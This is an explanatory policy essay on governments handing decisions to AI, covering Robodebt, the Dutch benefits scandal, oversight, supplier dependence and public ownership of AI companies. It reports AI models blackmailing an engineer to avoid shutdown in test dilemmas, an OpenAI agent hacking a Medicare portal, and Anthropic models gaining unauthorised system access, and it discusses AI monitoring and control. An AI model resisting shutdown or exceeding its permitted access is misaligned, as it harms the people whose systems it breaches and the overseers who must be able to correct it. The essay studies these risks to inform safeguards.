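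Parents who went to court usually lost, because for years the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law. Many parents could not see their full files. In 2017 a lawyer inside the tax authority, Sandra Palmen, warned that it had acted unlawfully in one group of cases, but her superiors set her memo aside. Two members of parliament and a few journalists kept pursuing the story.

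The court reversed its interpretation in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. It promised victims at least €30,000 each. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and compensation has taken years. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

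A rule that an official must make every decision might have slowed Robodebt, since someone would have had to look at the woman's payslips. It would have done little for the Dutch parents, who needed a less severe law, access to their files and a court willing to question the authority's interpretation. In both countries, government lawyers spotted the problem years before anyone fixed it.

### Australia's unfinished reform

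The Robodebt commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. The government accepted all its recommendations, at least in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. It consulted on a framework in late 2024, but in July 2026 it was still starting work on one and had asked the attorney-general to lead the project (iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*).

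Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September. It would require agencies to disclose where they use automation, let people override high-risk decisions, and give everyone affected a fast review (The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*). The government is unlikely to support it.

Parliament has meanwhile allowed more automation, one law at a time. By 2024, at least 46 provisions let a computer make decisions under particular acts. A bill that passed in August 2026 added more such provisions for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent disabilities. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, objected that the bill, as introduced, explicitly let computers exercise discretion, which as far as they knew no Australian law had done before.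 Such a provision would allow Level 4 for the kind of decision that Germany reserves for officials.

Under the same draft, only the agency's chief executive could replace a computer's decision with a better one, and the chief executive could not delegate that power to staff. Brennan and colleagues feared that few mistakes would reach the one person able to correct them. They would let software exercise discretion only where this clearly benefits the person concerned, but every example in the government's explanation of the bill involved rejecting a claim.

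The government made some concessions. The agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, and an independent reviewer will examine the changes in 2029 (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026)). Later amendments respond more directly to Robodebt by requiring the agency to tell participants that it believes they owe a debt and why, then give them 28 days to reply (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026)). Neither summary mentions removing the power to automate discretion. Plan Partners, a company that serves NDIS participants, lists a right to human review among the amendments (*NDIS Bill 2026 passes into law*), but the official summaries do not.

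Care for older people shows why the power to override matters. Since November 2025, human assessors have been unable to change an algorithm's classification of how much help someone needs at home. Aged Care Guide reports that reviews upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132 (59%). The algorithm's overall error rate is probably much lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to seek a review and persist with it. But the assessors who met these people might have corrected many of the mistakes immediately. In mid-2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, which the government opposed, and the minister promised a separate fix (Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). By September, according to Chaney, that fix covered only results that were "clearly incorrect".

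### Could an AI system hold formal authority?

Laws that let computers make decisions usually still attribute those decisions to a person. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel for people preparing legislation, says a law should name someone, usually a minister or agency head, who is "taken" to have made the computer's decision. A court then knows whom to hold responsible, even if that official has never heard of the case.

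To give an AI system formal authority, a legislature would have to drop this fiction and make the system itself the decision-maker. Granting it legal personality, the status that lets a company own property and be sued, would not be enough, because companies still act through human directors and staff. Similarly, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, but two human guardians act on its behalf.

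Constitutions would often have to change too. Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) notes that Diella's appointment was symbolic, because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens. Germany's Basic Law generally reserves the regular exercise of state authority for public servants who owe the state loyalty. It also guarantees access to the courts, which would be worth little if judges could check only that an agency had run the right software. Britain's Parliament could in theory give power to an AI system with an ordinary act, because Britain has no written constitution to prevent it.

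The legislature would also need a substitute for personal responsibility. The state could compensate people harmed by the system's mistakes, and a regulator could suspend the system to prevent repeated errors. These measures would not deter the system the way the threat of dismissal deters an official, though they might deter its developer.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) argues that law is losing control of AI even without such a change. AI systems are not legal persons and do not fear sanctions, so on this view applying legal rules to them is a category mistake, and states that build AI into their basic functions adopt a form of power they can't hold to account. But law regularly controls things that can't be punished, such as dams and aircraft, by making their owners and operators responsible. The SCHUFA ruling did this with a credit score. Veitch's concern is more convincing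 when the responsible person can no longer understand, change or switch off the system.

### How authority moves without a change in law

Who holds authority in practice depends on staffing, software and office routine as well as on statutes. A ministry doesn't need parliament's approval to halve the time officials have for each file, or to make them fill in a form whenever they reject the AI's advice. Most of these laws leave open whether human review actually works under such conditions.

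Software sometimes goes on making decisions that parliament has given to people. In 2022 Australia changed its law to give officials discretion over whether to cancel some jobseekers' payments. The department's system kept cancelling them automatically, and nearly 1,000 people lost their payments before officials paused it in 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found the cancellations unlawful. In October 2026 the department said it would resume some of its suspended penalties after IT changes and better staff training (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). Advocates replied that the department had not shown how it had fixed the problem.

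Agencies can also shift authority to a machine by choosing which step counts as the decision. Brennan and colleagues describe plans for Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) in which a staff member would interview a disabled person and enter the answers into an assessment tool, which would generate the support plan and budget. Staff could not amend the result, only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. An official would then approve the plan. The government's consultation papers treated the assessment as an input to that approval, so people could not appeal against it separately. A tribunal that thought the budget was too low could not raise it and could only send the person back for another assessment.

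## What would a government need before it could hand over decisions safely?

A government that lets AI make decisions runs five main risks. The system may behave badly in a situation that nobody tested. Officials may not notice its mistakes, or may have no way to correct them. The supplier may change the system or withdraw it. The staff who used to do the work may have left by the time the government wants to take the work back. A president, a minister or a few engineers may use the system to subvert the constitution.

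Before handing over decisions, a government would need a system that behaves well in new situations, officials who can overrule it, a supplier it can replace, staff who can resume the work, and protection against misuse by insiders. After a true handover, the government would no longer have those officials, that staff or a replaceable supplier, so safety would depend almost entirely on how the system behaves and who commands it.

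### Good behaviour in new situations

An agency can test an AI system only on cases it has thought of, but the system will eventually face some that the agency did not foresee, such as a new tax, a flood or a war. Some of the best public evidence on whether good behaviour carries over to such cases comes from Anthropic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied models that sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

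Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the tests, in which an AI behaved well. Bad behaviour in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the training examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

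The researchers got better results with a less direct method, training the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. This matched the 1% result with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did best on the broader audit. In another experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on stories about well-behaved AI and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

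A supplier could train a model to pass a ministry's acceptance tests without making it much more trustworthy, and the good scores would hide the problem. The ministry should probably keep its test cases secret and replace them often.

Later evidence from the same company is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which found a few methods that carry over to a few tests. Kutasov and colleagues say that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

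An incident in Australia shows how a harmless task can go wrong. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get unpublished data from a health statistics agency and failed. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, giving similar reassurance. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case is weak evidence of how often a product sold to a ministry would do this.

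Anthropic has had comparable trouble. Its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests, which were also run with some safeguards deliberately switched off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An AI tax agent told to find undeclared income might similarly try to bypass a bank's access controls.

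Even honest testing has limits. If a system makes serious mistakes at a rate p, the chance that it passes n realistic tests without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If an AI system makes no serious mistakes in 3,000 tests, a ministry can be fairly confident only that the system will make them in fewer than one in 1,000 cases. An agency with 300,000 cases a year could still see up to 300 serious mistakes. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the real cases, which they won't in a new kind of emergency.

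In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger says he thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but he is very worried about future ones. Current models may therefore be good enough for familiar government work with limited stakes, but nobody can yet show that a model would behave well with broad powers in a crisis.

### Officials who can notice and overrule mistakes

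Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, apparently learned of the breach twelve weeks after it happened. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September, using an address for tips from the public. Staff noticed the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. An agency that needs an outsider to tell it that an AI system has broken into its website may also struggle to notice subtler errors by a system it has chosen to use.

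Many proposals rely on an official to catch such errors. ARI, an American policy group, suggests that AI systems explain their recommendations to an official, who must formally approve high-stakes outcomes. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

Experiments suggest that officials are less gullible than this, but not necessarily better at catching errors. *‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers received advice from a realistic mock system for predicting crime. The advice either matched or contradicted their professional intuition, and came with or without an explanation. Officers trusted and followed advice that agreed with what they already thought, and explanations made no difference to their trust. Such officers might correct a foolish recommendation, but they would also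 reject a sound one that challenged a prejudice. The result also casts doubt on whether explanations will make approval meaningful.

In three other Dutch experiments, participants assessed teachers using predictions from an algorithm or a human expert that conflicted with other evidence. The first two, with 605 and 904 participants, found no general automation bias. In the second, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance, whether from the algorithm or the human expert, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The third tested 1,345 civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal and did not find this pattern, perhaps because the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

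There is less evidence about security staff, but Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested the general public on a security task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, but this overreliance levelled off among people who knew more. So a short training course could make officials overconfident in the system.

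Real officials have sometimes done better. At a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave some families the wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were more likely to override a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though this could require a supervisor's approval. The staff also had information from the calls. An official who sees only the AI's summary of a file has much less information to judge by.

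In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. Green argues that such rules can do harm by reassuring the public about faulty systems and shifting blame to the officials who operate them. He proposes instead that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan.

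A simple calculation supports Green. Suppose reviewers catch half of an AI system's mistakes but also overturn 3% of its correct decisions. If the system gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong, the reviewers fix 100 and spoil 24, leaving 124 errors. If it gets only 20 wrong, the same reviewers fix 10 and spoil about 29, leaving 39. In general, review reduces errors only if

e·h > (1 − e)·f,

where e is the system's error rate, h is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of its correct decisions that they overturn. As systems improve, reviewers have to be more and more selective to be of any use.

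The formula treats all errors as equal, but they often aren't. An agency could let officials cancel a penalty but not add one, so that their mistakes would cost the state some money but never harm an innocent person. The formula also ignores that review can keep someone answerable. Green's alternative has a weakness too, because the public would have to judge technical evidence that an agency has a strong interest in presenting favorably.

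An agency could test whether the oversight required by law works by secretly planting wrong recommendations among real ones and publishing how many its officials caught.

### A supplier the government can replace

A government can depend on its supplier for the model weights, updates, and the computing capacity to run the model. Owning only one of these gives limited protection. A ministry with a copy of the weights but no data centre can't use them. A ministry with both could keep running the model for a while, but without updates it would gradually fall behind new laws and new kinds of fraud.

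Forethought's 2025 essay on the US government's slow adoption of AI argues that suppliers could use their position to avoid oversight and promote their own agendas. Agencies without experienced staff couldn't compare products or check what they had bought. The essay also predicts that frontier AI development will become more concentrated, so governments would have less bargaining power the longer they wait to adopt AI. The argument isn't based on measurements, but it is plausible, because a regulator that can't work without a company's model will hesitate to suspend that company's licence.

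After the president's order against Anthropic, many civilian agencies dropped Claude within days, but the Pentagon had six months to do so. An assistant that summarises documents is fairly easy to replace, but replacing a model takes longer once staff have connected it to classified data, tested it for particular missions and built it into other software.

A government could reduce the danger of relying on a supplier's model by negotiating a right to keep running a fixed version if the supplier withdraws. It could also refuse any update until it had tested it on a set of past cases, and keep a second model from another company ready as a backup. The backup should be built on a different underlying model, because two products that share one may also share its faults. An agency could then switch to the backup for a week each year to find out what fails.

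All of this costs money, and suppliers will be reluctant to hand over weights that rivals would want to steal. A small country probably can't afford enough computing capacity to run a frontier model for its whole government. It may not need one, since a downloadable model several months behind the best is likely to be good enough for most tax returns and permits. Military and cyber work is harder, because a lag of a few months could matter a great deal.

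### Staff who can take the work back

People lose skills they don't use, sometimes quickly. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the technology arrived and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

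Aviation has dealt with skill loss from automation for longer than government has. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because it was concerned that heavy autopilot use was eroding their skills. Airlines can do this cheaply on quiet flights and in simulators. A benefits agency could have staff decide some cases without AI, but it would have to defend the extra cost every year, even when nothing had gone wrong.

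Staff also need procedures, working software and records they can read. An experienced auditor can do little if the old case system no longer runs, or if the reasons for past decisions are stored in a format that only the supplier's model can search.

Most governments still meet this requirement because they have delegated so little that most of the people who did the work still do it. That could change quickly if agencies rush to automate. Forethought suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts that agencies could borrow. These teams could help test or repair a system, but they couldn't replace people who know how to judge a disability claim.

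### Protection against a faction

An AI system can be well aligned, well supervised and easy to replace, and still help the people in charge of it stage a coup.

One proposal is law-following AI. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws even when their users order them to, at least in high-stakes government work. They call an agent that is loyal but willing to break the law an "AI henchman". A human official given an illegal order may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, but an AI henchman has neither motive. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that the law could place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights.

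It would be easy to decide that an AI system should refuse an order to audit everyone who donated to an opposition party. Australia's Robodebt scheme would have been much harder, because for years no court settled whether its method was lawful. A system that accepted the department's position that it was lawful would have sent out the debts. If the system had relied on its own reading of the law instead, it would have been right, but it would also have overruled an elected government on a disputed legal question.

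Designers would have to choose how likely an action must be to be illegal before the system refuses to carry it out. A threshold of 10% would block a lot of lawful government, while one of 90% would allow almost any action that a skilled lawyer could defend. A better rule would set a low threshold for acts that no court could undo in time, such as keeping legislators out of parliament, and a high one for acts that can be reversed, such as collecting a disputed tax that the state could later refund.

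Even a perfect law-following system would offer little protection against a faction that could rewrite the law or pack the courts. It would also be useless if engineers could secretly retrain it, or if its good behaviour did not carry over to a coup, which would be about as unfamiliar as a situation could be for a model. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, published in 2026, mentions a more modest rule, that government systems must not help undermine the constitutional order. The paper says that this too would be hard to assess.

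Forethought also proposes ways for people outside the executive to find out about misuse. The first is to log the US government's use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records, which officials can't lawfully delete at will. AI companies often can't provide this evidence, because their government contracts may forbid them to keep any data. The logs would be expensive to protect, and a foreign spy who obtained them could learn almost everything an agency had been doing.

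Software could also report suspicious AI activity automatically to a congressional committee, or to something like the secret court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. False alarms would be a serious problem. If a monitor examined a million AI sessions a day and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, the committee would get 1,000 false reports daily. It would need AI to sort them, and would then have to trust that AI. Forethought is hopeful about such auditing because AI systems write out their reasoning, but Lindsey warns that the written reasoning may become less reliable as models do more thinking without writing it down.

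Better protection for whistleblowers would let people in national security agencies take their concerns to Congress. Automating an agency makes this safeguard more necessary but also weaker, because fewer employees remain who could notice anything wrong. This is a deeper problem than the usual objection, which is that more secrets would leak.

Forethought's remaining proposal is to help legislatures and courts use AI themselves, through training, custom tools and technical experts. It would also revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. Without such help, a committee with a few dozen staff can't keep track of what an agency does with thousands of AI agents. But if judges and legislators used the same model as the agency, they could miss the same mistakes, and the company that makes the model would have influence over all three branches.

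Forethought accepts that such rules may slow the adoption of AI, and takes seriously the objection that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. It prefers safeguards that sacrifice little capability. Some might speed up adoption, since cautious officials may be more willing to use a system if they know someone else is checking it. According to Forethought, democratic oversight of AI in surveillance, policing and the military is not in place in the United States and is not on track to be. Congress could add such oversight to the defence and intelligence bills it passes every year.

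### A tax office that hands its audits to AI

Australia's tax office is still near the start of handing decisions to AI. It denies using AI to make compliance decisions or determine what taxpayers owe (Santhebennur, 2026, *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations*). A tax specialist had questioned how it could issue more than 84,000 penalty notices to company directors in one financial year. In September, iTnews reported that the office had begun some preliminary work on AI agents (*ATO culture keeps a cap on agentic AI ambitions*).

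Imagine a tax office with 500 auditors who complete 20,000 audits a year. It gives the work to AI in stages and eventually completes 200,000 a year.

| Step | What the office should have first | Can it go back? |
|---|---|---|
| AI chooses which returns to audit | Secret tests on past returns, and a log of every change to the selection rules | Yes, within days |
| AI drafts each audit and an auditor approves it | Time for auditors to check the original documents | Yes, within weeks |
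| AI sends out tax bills unless an auditor stops it | A measured error rate, and a pause in collection when someone objects | Yes for the office, but not always for the taxpayer |
| The office cuts its auditors from 500 to 100 | A tested backup model and regular practice without AI | Partly, over several years |
| The office closes its old case system | Its own copy of the records in a readable format | Only at great cost |
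| The tax code becomes so complex that only AI can apply it | A simpler version that people could apply in an emergency | Probably not |

With the models of late 2026, an office could reasonably take the first two steps. The third seems defensible only for simple errors, such as a salary that the employer reported but the taxpayer left out. A refund will correct most wrong bills, but it won't bring back a small business that closed because it couldn't pay.

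Staff cuts are harder to reverse than giving AI new authority. A minister who let AI send out tax bills would probably have to defend the decision in parliament. Cutting the number of auditors to 100 would do more to turn delegation into a handover, but it might appear only as a saving in the budget.

How quickly the office could recover depends on how many auditors it keeps. If each auditor can train one recruit a year, and recruits can then train others, the number of auditors doubles every year. Starting from n auditors, the office needs

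log₂(500/n) years

to get back to 500. That is about 2.3 years from 100 auditors and 4.6 years from 20. With none left, the office has nobody to do the training. These figures are optimistic, because few people could teach auditing after a year in the job.

The 100 auditors could also measure the AI's accuracy. At the old pace they could complete 4,000 audits a year by hand, or 2% of the new total. The office should choose those cases at random and hide the AI's conclusions until the auditors have reached their own. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, they will find about 80 errors, enough to place the true rate between roughly 1.6% and 2.4%. These audits would also keep them in practice.

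Money could still make the change permanent. If the 180,000 extra audits bring in an average of €2,000 each, the government gains €360 million a year and will soon plan its spending around that money. It would then have a strong reason to keep the system running even if the error rate rose, much as the expected savings made Robodebt hard to stop.

The office would also need protection from its own government. In September 1972 President Nixon's counsel, John Dean, gave the head of the US tax service, Johnnie Walters, a list of hundreds of political opponents to investigate. Walters took it to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in his safe. With an AI system, an official might be able to target opponents without a list. A small change to the selection rules could raise the risk score of anyone who gave to certain charities, and each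 audit would look routine. The office could require two people from different agencies to approve any change to the rules, and send a copy of the change to a court or a parliamentary committee the same day.

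## Would public ownership or citizen panels give the public control of AI?

Auditors, courts and parliamentary committees can stop officials from misusing an AI system, but they give ordinary people little say in what AI companies build. In 2026 both OpenAI and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed making the American public a part-owner of those companies. Others have proposed building models that the public owns from the start, or asking panels of citizens how models should behave.

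The proposals differ mainly in the rights they would transfer. People could gain income from an AI company, votes at its shareholder meetings, access to its model weights, a say in when it releases a model, or a say in how its models behave. Having one of these rights doesn't give people the others. A pensioner whose fund owns shares in an airline gets some of its profits but has no influence over its safety checks.

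| Proposal | Income | Votes | Weights | Release | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 5% public fund | A little | Not settled | No | No | No |
| Sanders's 50% fund | Potentially a lot | Yes, through a commission | No | Only through company boards | Only through company boards |
| Full nationalization | To the government | All, to the government | To the government | To the government | To the government |
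| Widely held private companies | To shareholders | To shareholders | No | Government rules | Shareholders, within government rules |
| A public model such as Switzerland's Apertus | No | No | To everyone | To its public developers | Anyone can retrain a copy |
| Company consultations | No | No | No | No | Advice only |
| Citizens' assembly | No | No | No | Usually advice only | Usually advice only |

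### OpenAI's 5% and Sanders's 50%

Sam Altman wants every leading American AI laboratory, including OpenAI, to put 5% of its equity into a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays Alaskans a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. Tom's Hardware reports that none of the other companies has indicated it would join. Altman first pitched a government stake in early 2025, long before officials delayed GPT-5.6.

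At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake is worth $42.6 billion. If the fund sold the shares and divided the money among 340 million Americans, each would get a single payment of about $125. If it kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value each year, each person would get about $6 a year. Contributions from the other laboratories would raise these amounts, but they would have to be enormous to give people enough to live on.

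Sanders would take ten times as large a share. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A company with other lines of business would have to separate its AI business so that the public would get half of it. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders' office, estimates that the shares would be worth $7 trillion and could initially pay everyone more than $1,000 a year.

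A $1,000 dividend for 340 million people would cost $340 billion, or about 4.9% of a $7 trillion fund. The bill lets Congress spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value each year, but it forbids the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Since the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out about $680 billion in total. Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms don't yet make a profit. The $1,000 is therefore a guess about how profitable AI will become, and the first cheques could be much smaller.

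Sanders cares at least as much about the shares' voting power. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would use it to block decisions that hurt the public, such as ones likely to cost many people their jobs. Sanders said in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Altman was "not enthusiastic" when they discussed the plan.

Shareholders elect a company's directors, who appoint a chief executive to run it. Shareholders don't normally decide which products the company launches, so a commission that wanted to stop a model would usually have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the model could launch before the commission succeeded. A commission with exactly half the votes could block a resolution but not pass one alone.

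Owning half the stock may not give the fund half the votes, because many technology founders hold shares with extra votes. Suppose a founder has 10 million shares with ten votes each, and other investors have 90 million shares with one vote each. The company gives the fund 100 million new one-vote shares. The fund now owns half the company but has only 34% of the votes, the same as the founder. To avoid this, the law would have to give the fund shares with more votes or reduce the votes attached to the founder's shares.

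The president would nominate the commission's seven members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They might find it hard to stay independent. In 2025 President Trump dismissed several directors of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, and left its board without enough members to make major decisions. A president who could do the same to Sanders's commission would gain great influence over every large AI company in the country at once, which would considerably help a president who planned to use AI against opponents.

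### Where the plans stood in December 2026

By early December there was no public sign that OpenAI and the government had agreed on a stake, and the Sanders bill had not become law. Roll Call judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

State shareholding in general has meanwhile become common. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, counted 30 equity or similar deals by July. According to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, the government held stakes in 41 companies by 1 December, and Trump had reportedly raised the idea of investing in the chip designer Nvidia.

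Trump has described public stakes in AI companies much as Altman and Sanders have, as a way to make the public a partner in the industry. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributes his interest to the prospect of profit rather than populism. A company that gives shares to a friendly administration can't choose who will vote them later, and Trump's successors may want something else from them. Mueller's *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (2026) reports that progressives are already considering how they could use such stakes for their own goals after the 2028 election.

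### The Intel stake

The closest precedent for the OpenAI proposal is the US government's stake in Intel, the struggling American chipmaker. For decades Washington had supported companies with grants and tax breaks but generally avoided owning them (Harrell, 2025, *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*). In August 2025 the government took 9.9% of Intel by converting grants under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, into shares at $20.47 each.

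The deal gave the government a financial interest but very little formal control. The government got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. By July 2026 the shares had risen nearly 400%, although Axios notes that other chip stocks had also climbed. By then, the shares the government had received in place of about $8.9 billion in grants were worth more than $40 billion.

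Trump did not need shareholder votes to influence Intel. Two weeks before the deal, he publicly demanded that its chief executive resign, then dropped the demand after they met. Intel's shares later reached a record high after he promoted a chip deal with Apple. Other companies that want the president's goodwill now have a reason to buy from Intel, whatever they think of its chips.

The government's stake in Intel may also not last. A shareholder has sued Intel's board, the Commerce Department and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, to undo it. Fortune (2026) reports that if the shareholder wins, investors would question whether any of the government's holdings will last. One fund manager who owns Intel shares had refused to buy more because of this uncertainty.

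The government's stake in Intel is an imperfect guide to AI companies. The US government already had money it could convert into Intel shares, whereas a deal with OpenAI would probably need a new law. The government also effectively decided whether GPT-5.6 could be released, a power it does not have over Intel's next chip.

### When the regulator owns shares

A government that owned 5% of OpenAI would have a financial interest in letting the company release its next model. The Cato Institute worries that a part-owner will hesitate to enforce costly rules. This risk grows with the size of the stake. Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that Sanders's plan would give the government a reason to make sure AI companies never fail.

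One reply is that the government already has a financial interest in AI companies' success, because the 21% federal corporate tax gives the Treasury about a fifth of any profit they report. A further 5% of what remains doesn't change much. This is a good reply to the objection to Altman's plan, but a poor one in the case of Sanders's.

Suppose an early release would bring a company an extra profit of ΔV but cause expected harm of H to other people. The government taxes profits at a rate t and owns a share s of the company. Officials count only a fraction w of the harm, because the money appears in the budget while the harm is uncertain and spread over many people. They will allow the release if

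[t + (1 − t)·s]·ΔV > w·H.

Suppose a release would add $20 billion to a company's profit but cause $30 billion in harm, which makes it a bad idea. If officials count only a third of the harm, they weigh $10 billion against the government's gain. The government would gain $4.2 billion from tax alone, or $5 billion if it also had a 5% stake in the company, so officials would still reject the release. With a 50% stake, the government would gain $12.1 billion, and officials would approve it. With these figures, the decision changes once the stake passes about 37%.

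Officials who counted the full harm would refuse the release however large the public's stake was. The shares therefore do damage mainly when officials already give too little weight to harm, which is fairly likely with a new technology.

A tax would also treat competitors alike. If the government owned part of OpenAI alone, it might be tempted to approve OpenAI's models faster than Anthropic's. David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud company io.net, told Axios that a stake would give one company "a government stamp of approval". Altman's plan for every laboratory to contribute the same percentage would reduce this problem, but the government would still gain from being lenient with the whole industry.

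Governments have some experience of separating ownership from regulation, and the OECD advises them to keep the officials who manage their shares apart from those who regulate the companies. But it can be hard to prove that the roles are separate. The US Treasury owned part of General Motors until December 2013. Two months later, the company began recalling cars with faulty ignition switches, a defect the federal safety regulator had missed for years. Congressional investigators mainly blamed the regulator's poor understanding of airbags, but it would not have been suspected of protecting the government's investment if the government had owned no shares.

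A public fund can also avoid owning shares in companies that its government regulates. Alaska's fund gets its money from oil but holds a wide mix of investments around the world, and Norway's oil fund buys shares only abroad. An American AI fund could do the same by gradually selling its AI shares and buying shares in other companies. The public would still receive income from the fund but would no longer have shareholder votes in the AI companies. Sanders's ban on selling rules this out because he wants the public to keep those votes.

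His bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but that answers only part of Kimball's objection. Congress could still rescue a failing company with other money, and would be under pressure to do so if millions of households relied on its dividends. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, prefers something simpler: "JUST. TAX. THEM." A profits tax would bring in little until the companies made profits, whereas shares can gain value earlier. But a tax seems to be the better way to spread income without giving officials a new reason to protect particular companies.

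### The case for full nationalization

Supporters of full nationalization would say that partial ownership gives the public the risks of a business without the power to direct it. A fund with half the votes would have to bargain with executives who know far more about the models and with private investors who want a return. A sole owner could tell a laboratory to slow down or share its safety research with other laboratories, without having to show that this would help the share price. If the government owned every leading laboratory, it could also end the race between them, at least within one country. Charles Jennings, a former AI company head, argued in Politico in 2023 that nationalization was the only way to control AI.

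Another argument is based on fairness. Sanders says AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge and the creative work of tens of millions of people, so the gains should not go to a few owners. This supports giving the public income from AI more directly than it supports public management of AI. A country can, for example, own its oil and still pay a private company to drill for it.

If the government had to pay full compensation, buying OpenAI alone would cost about $2,500 for every American at the company's March valuation. A proposal on Schneier on Security would turn OpenAI and Anthropic into national laboratories only if the markets reject them. This is more practical because a failed company would be cheap and its researchers would have fewer other places to go. But the government would get control only after the technology had turned out to be worth less than investors had hoped, or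 after the company had released whatever the public wanted to stop.

A bigger difficulty is that nationalization gives control to the government, and not necessarily to the public. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed. Vice-President Harry Truman learned about it only after President Roosevelt died.

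An AGI project would probably be secret for similar reasons. Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the government involved partly to keep foreign spies from stealing model weights, but the locked buildings and security clearances that stop spies also keep out journalists and most legislators. A government can nationalize AI to protect it or to give voters control over it, but the security measures make voter control harder.

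### Private companies that anyone can own

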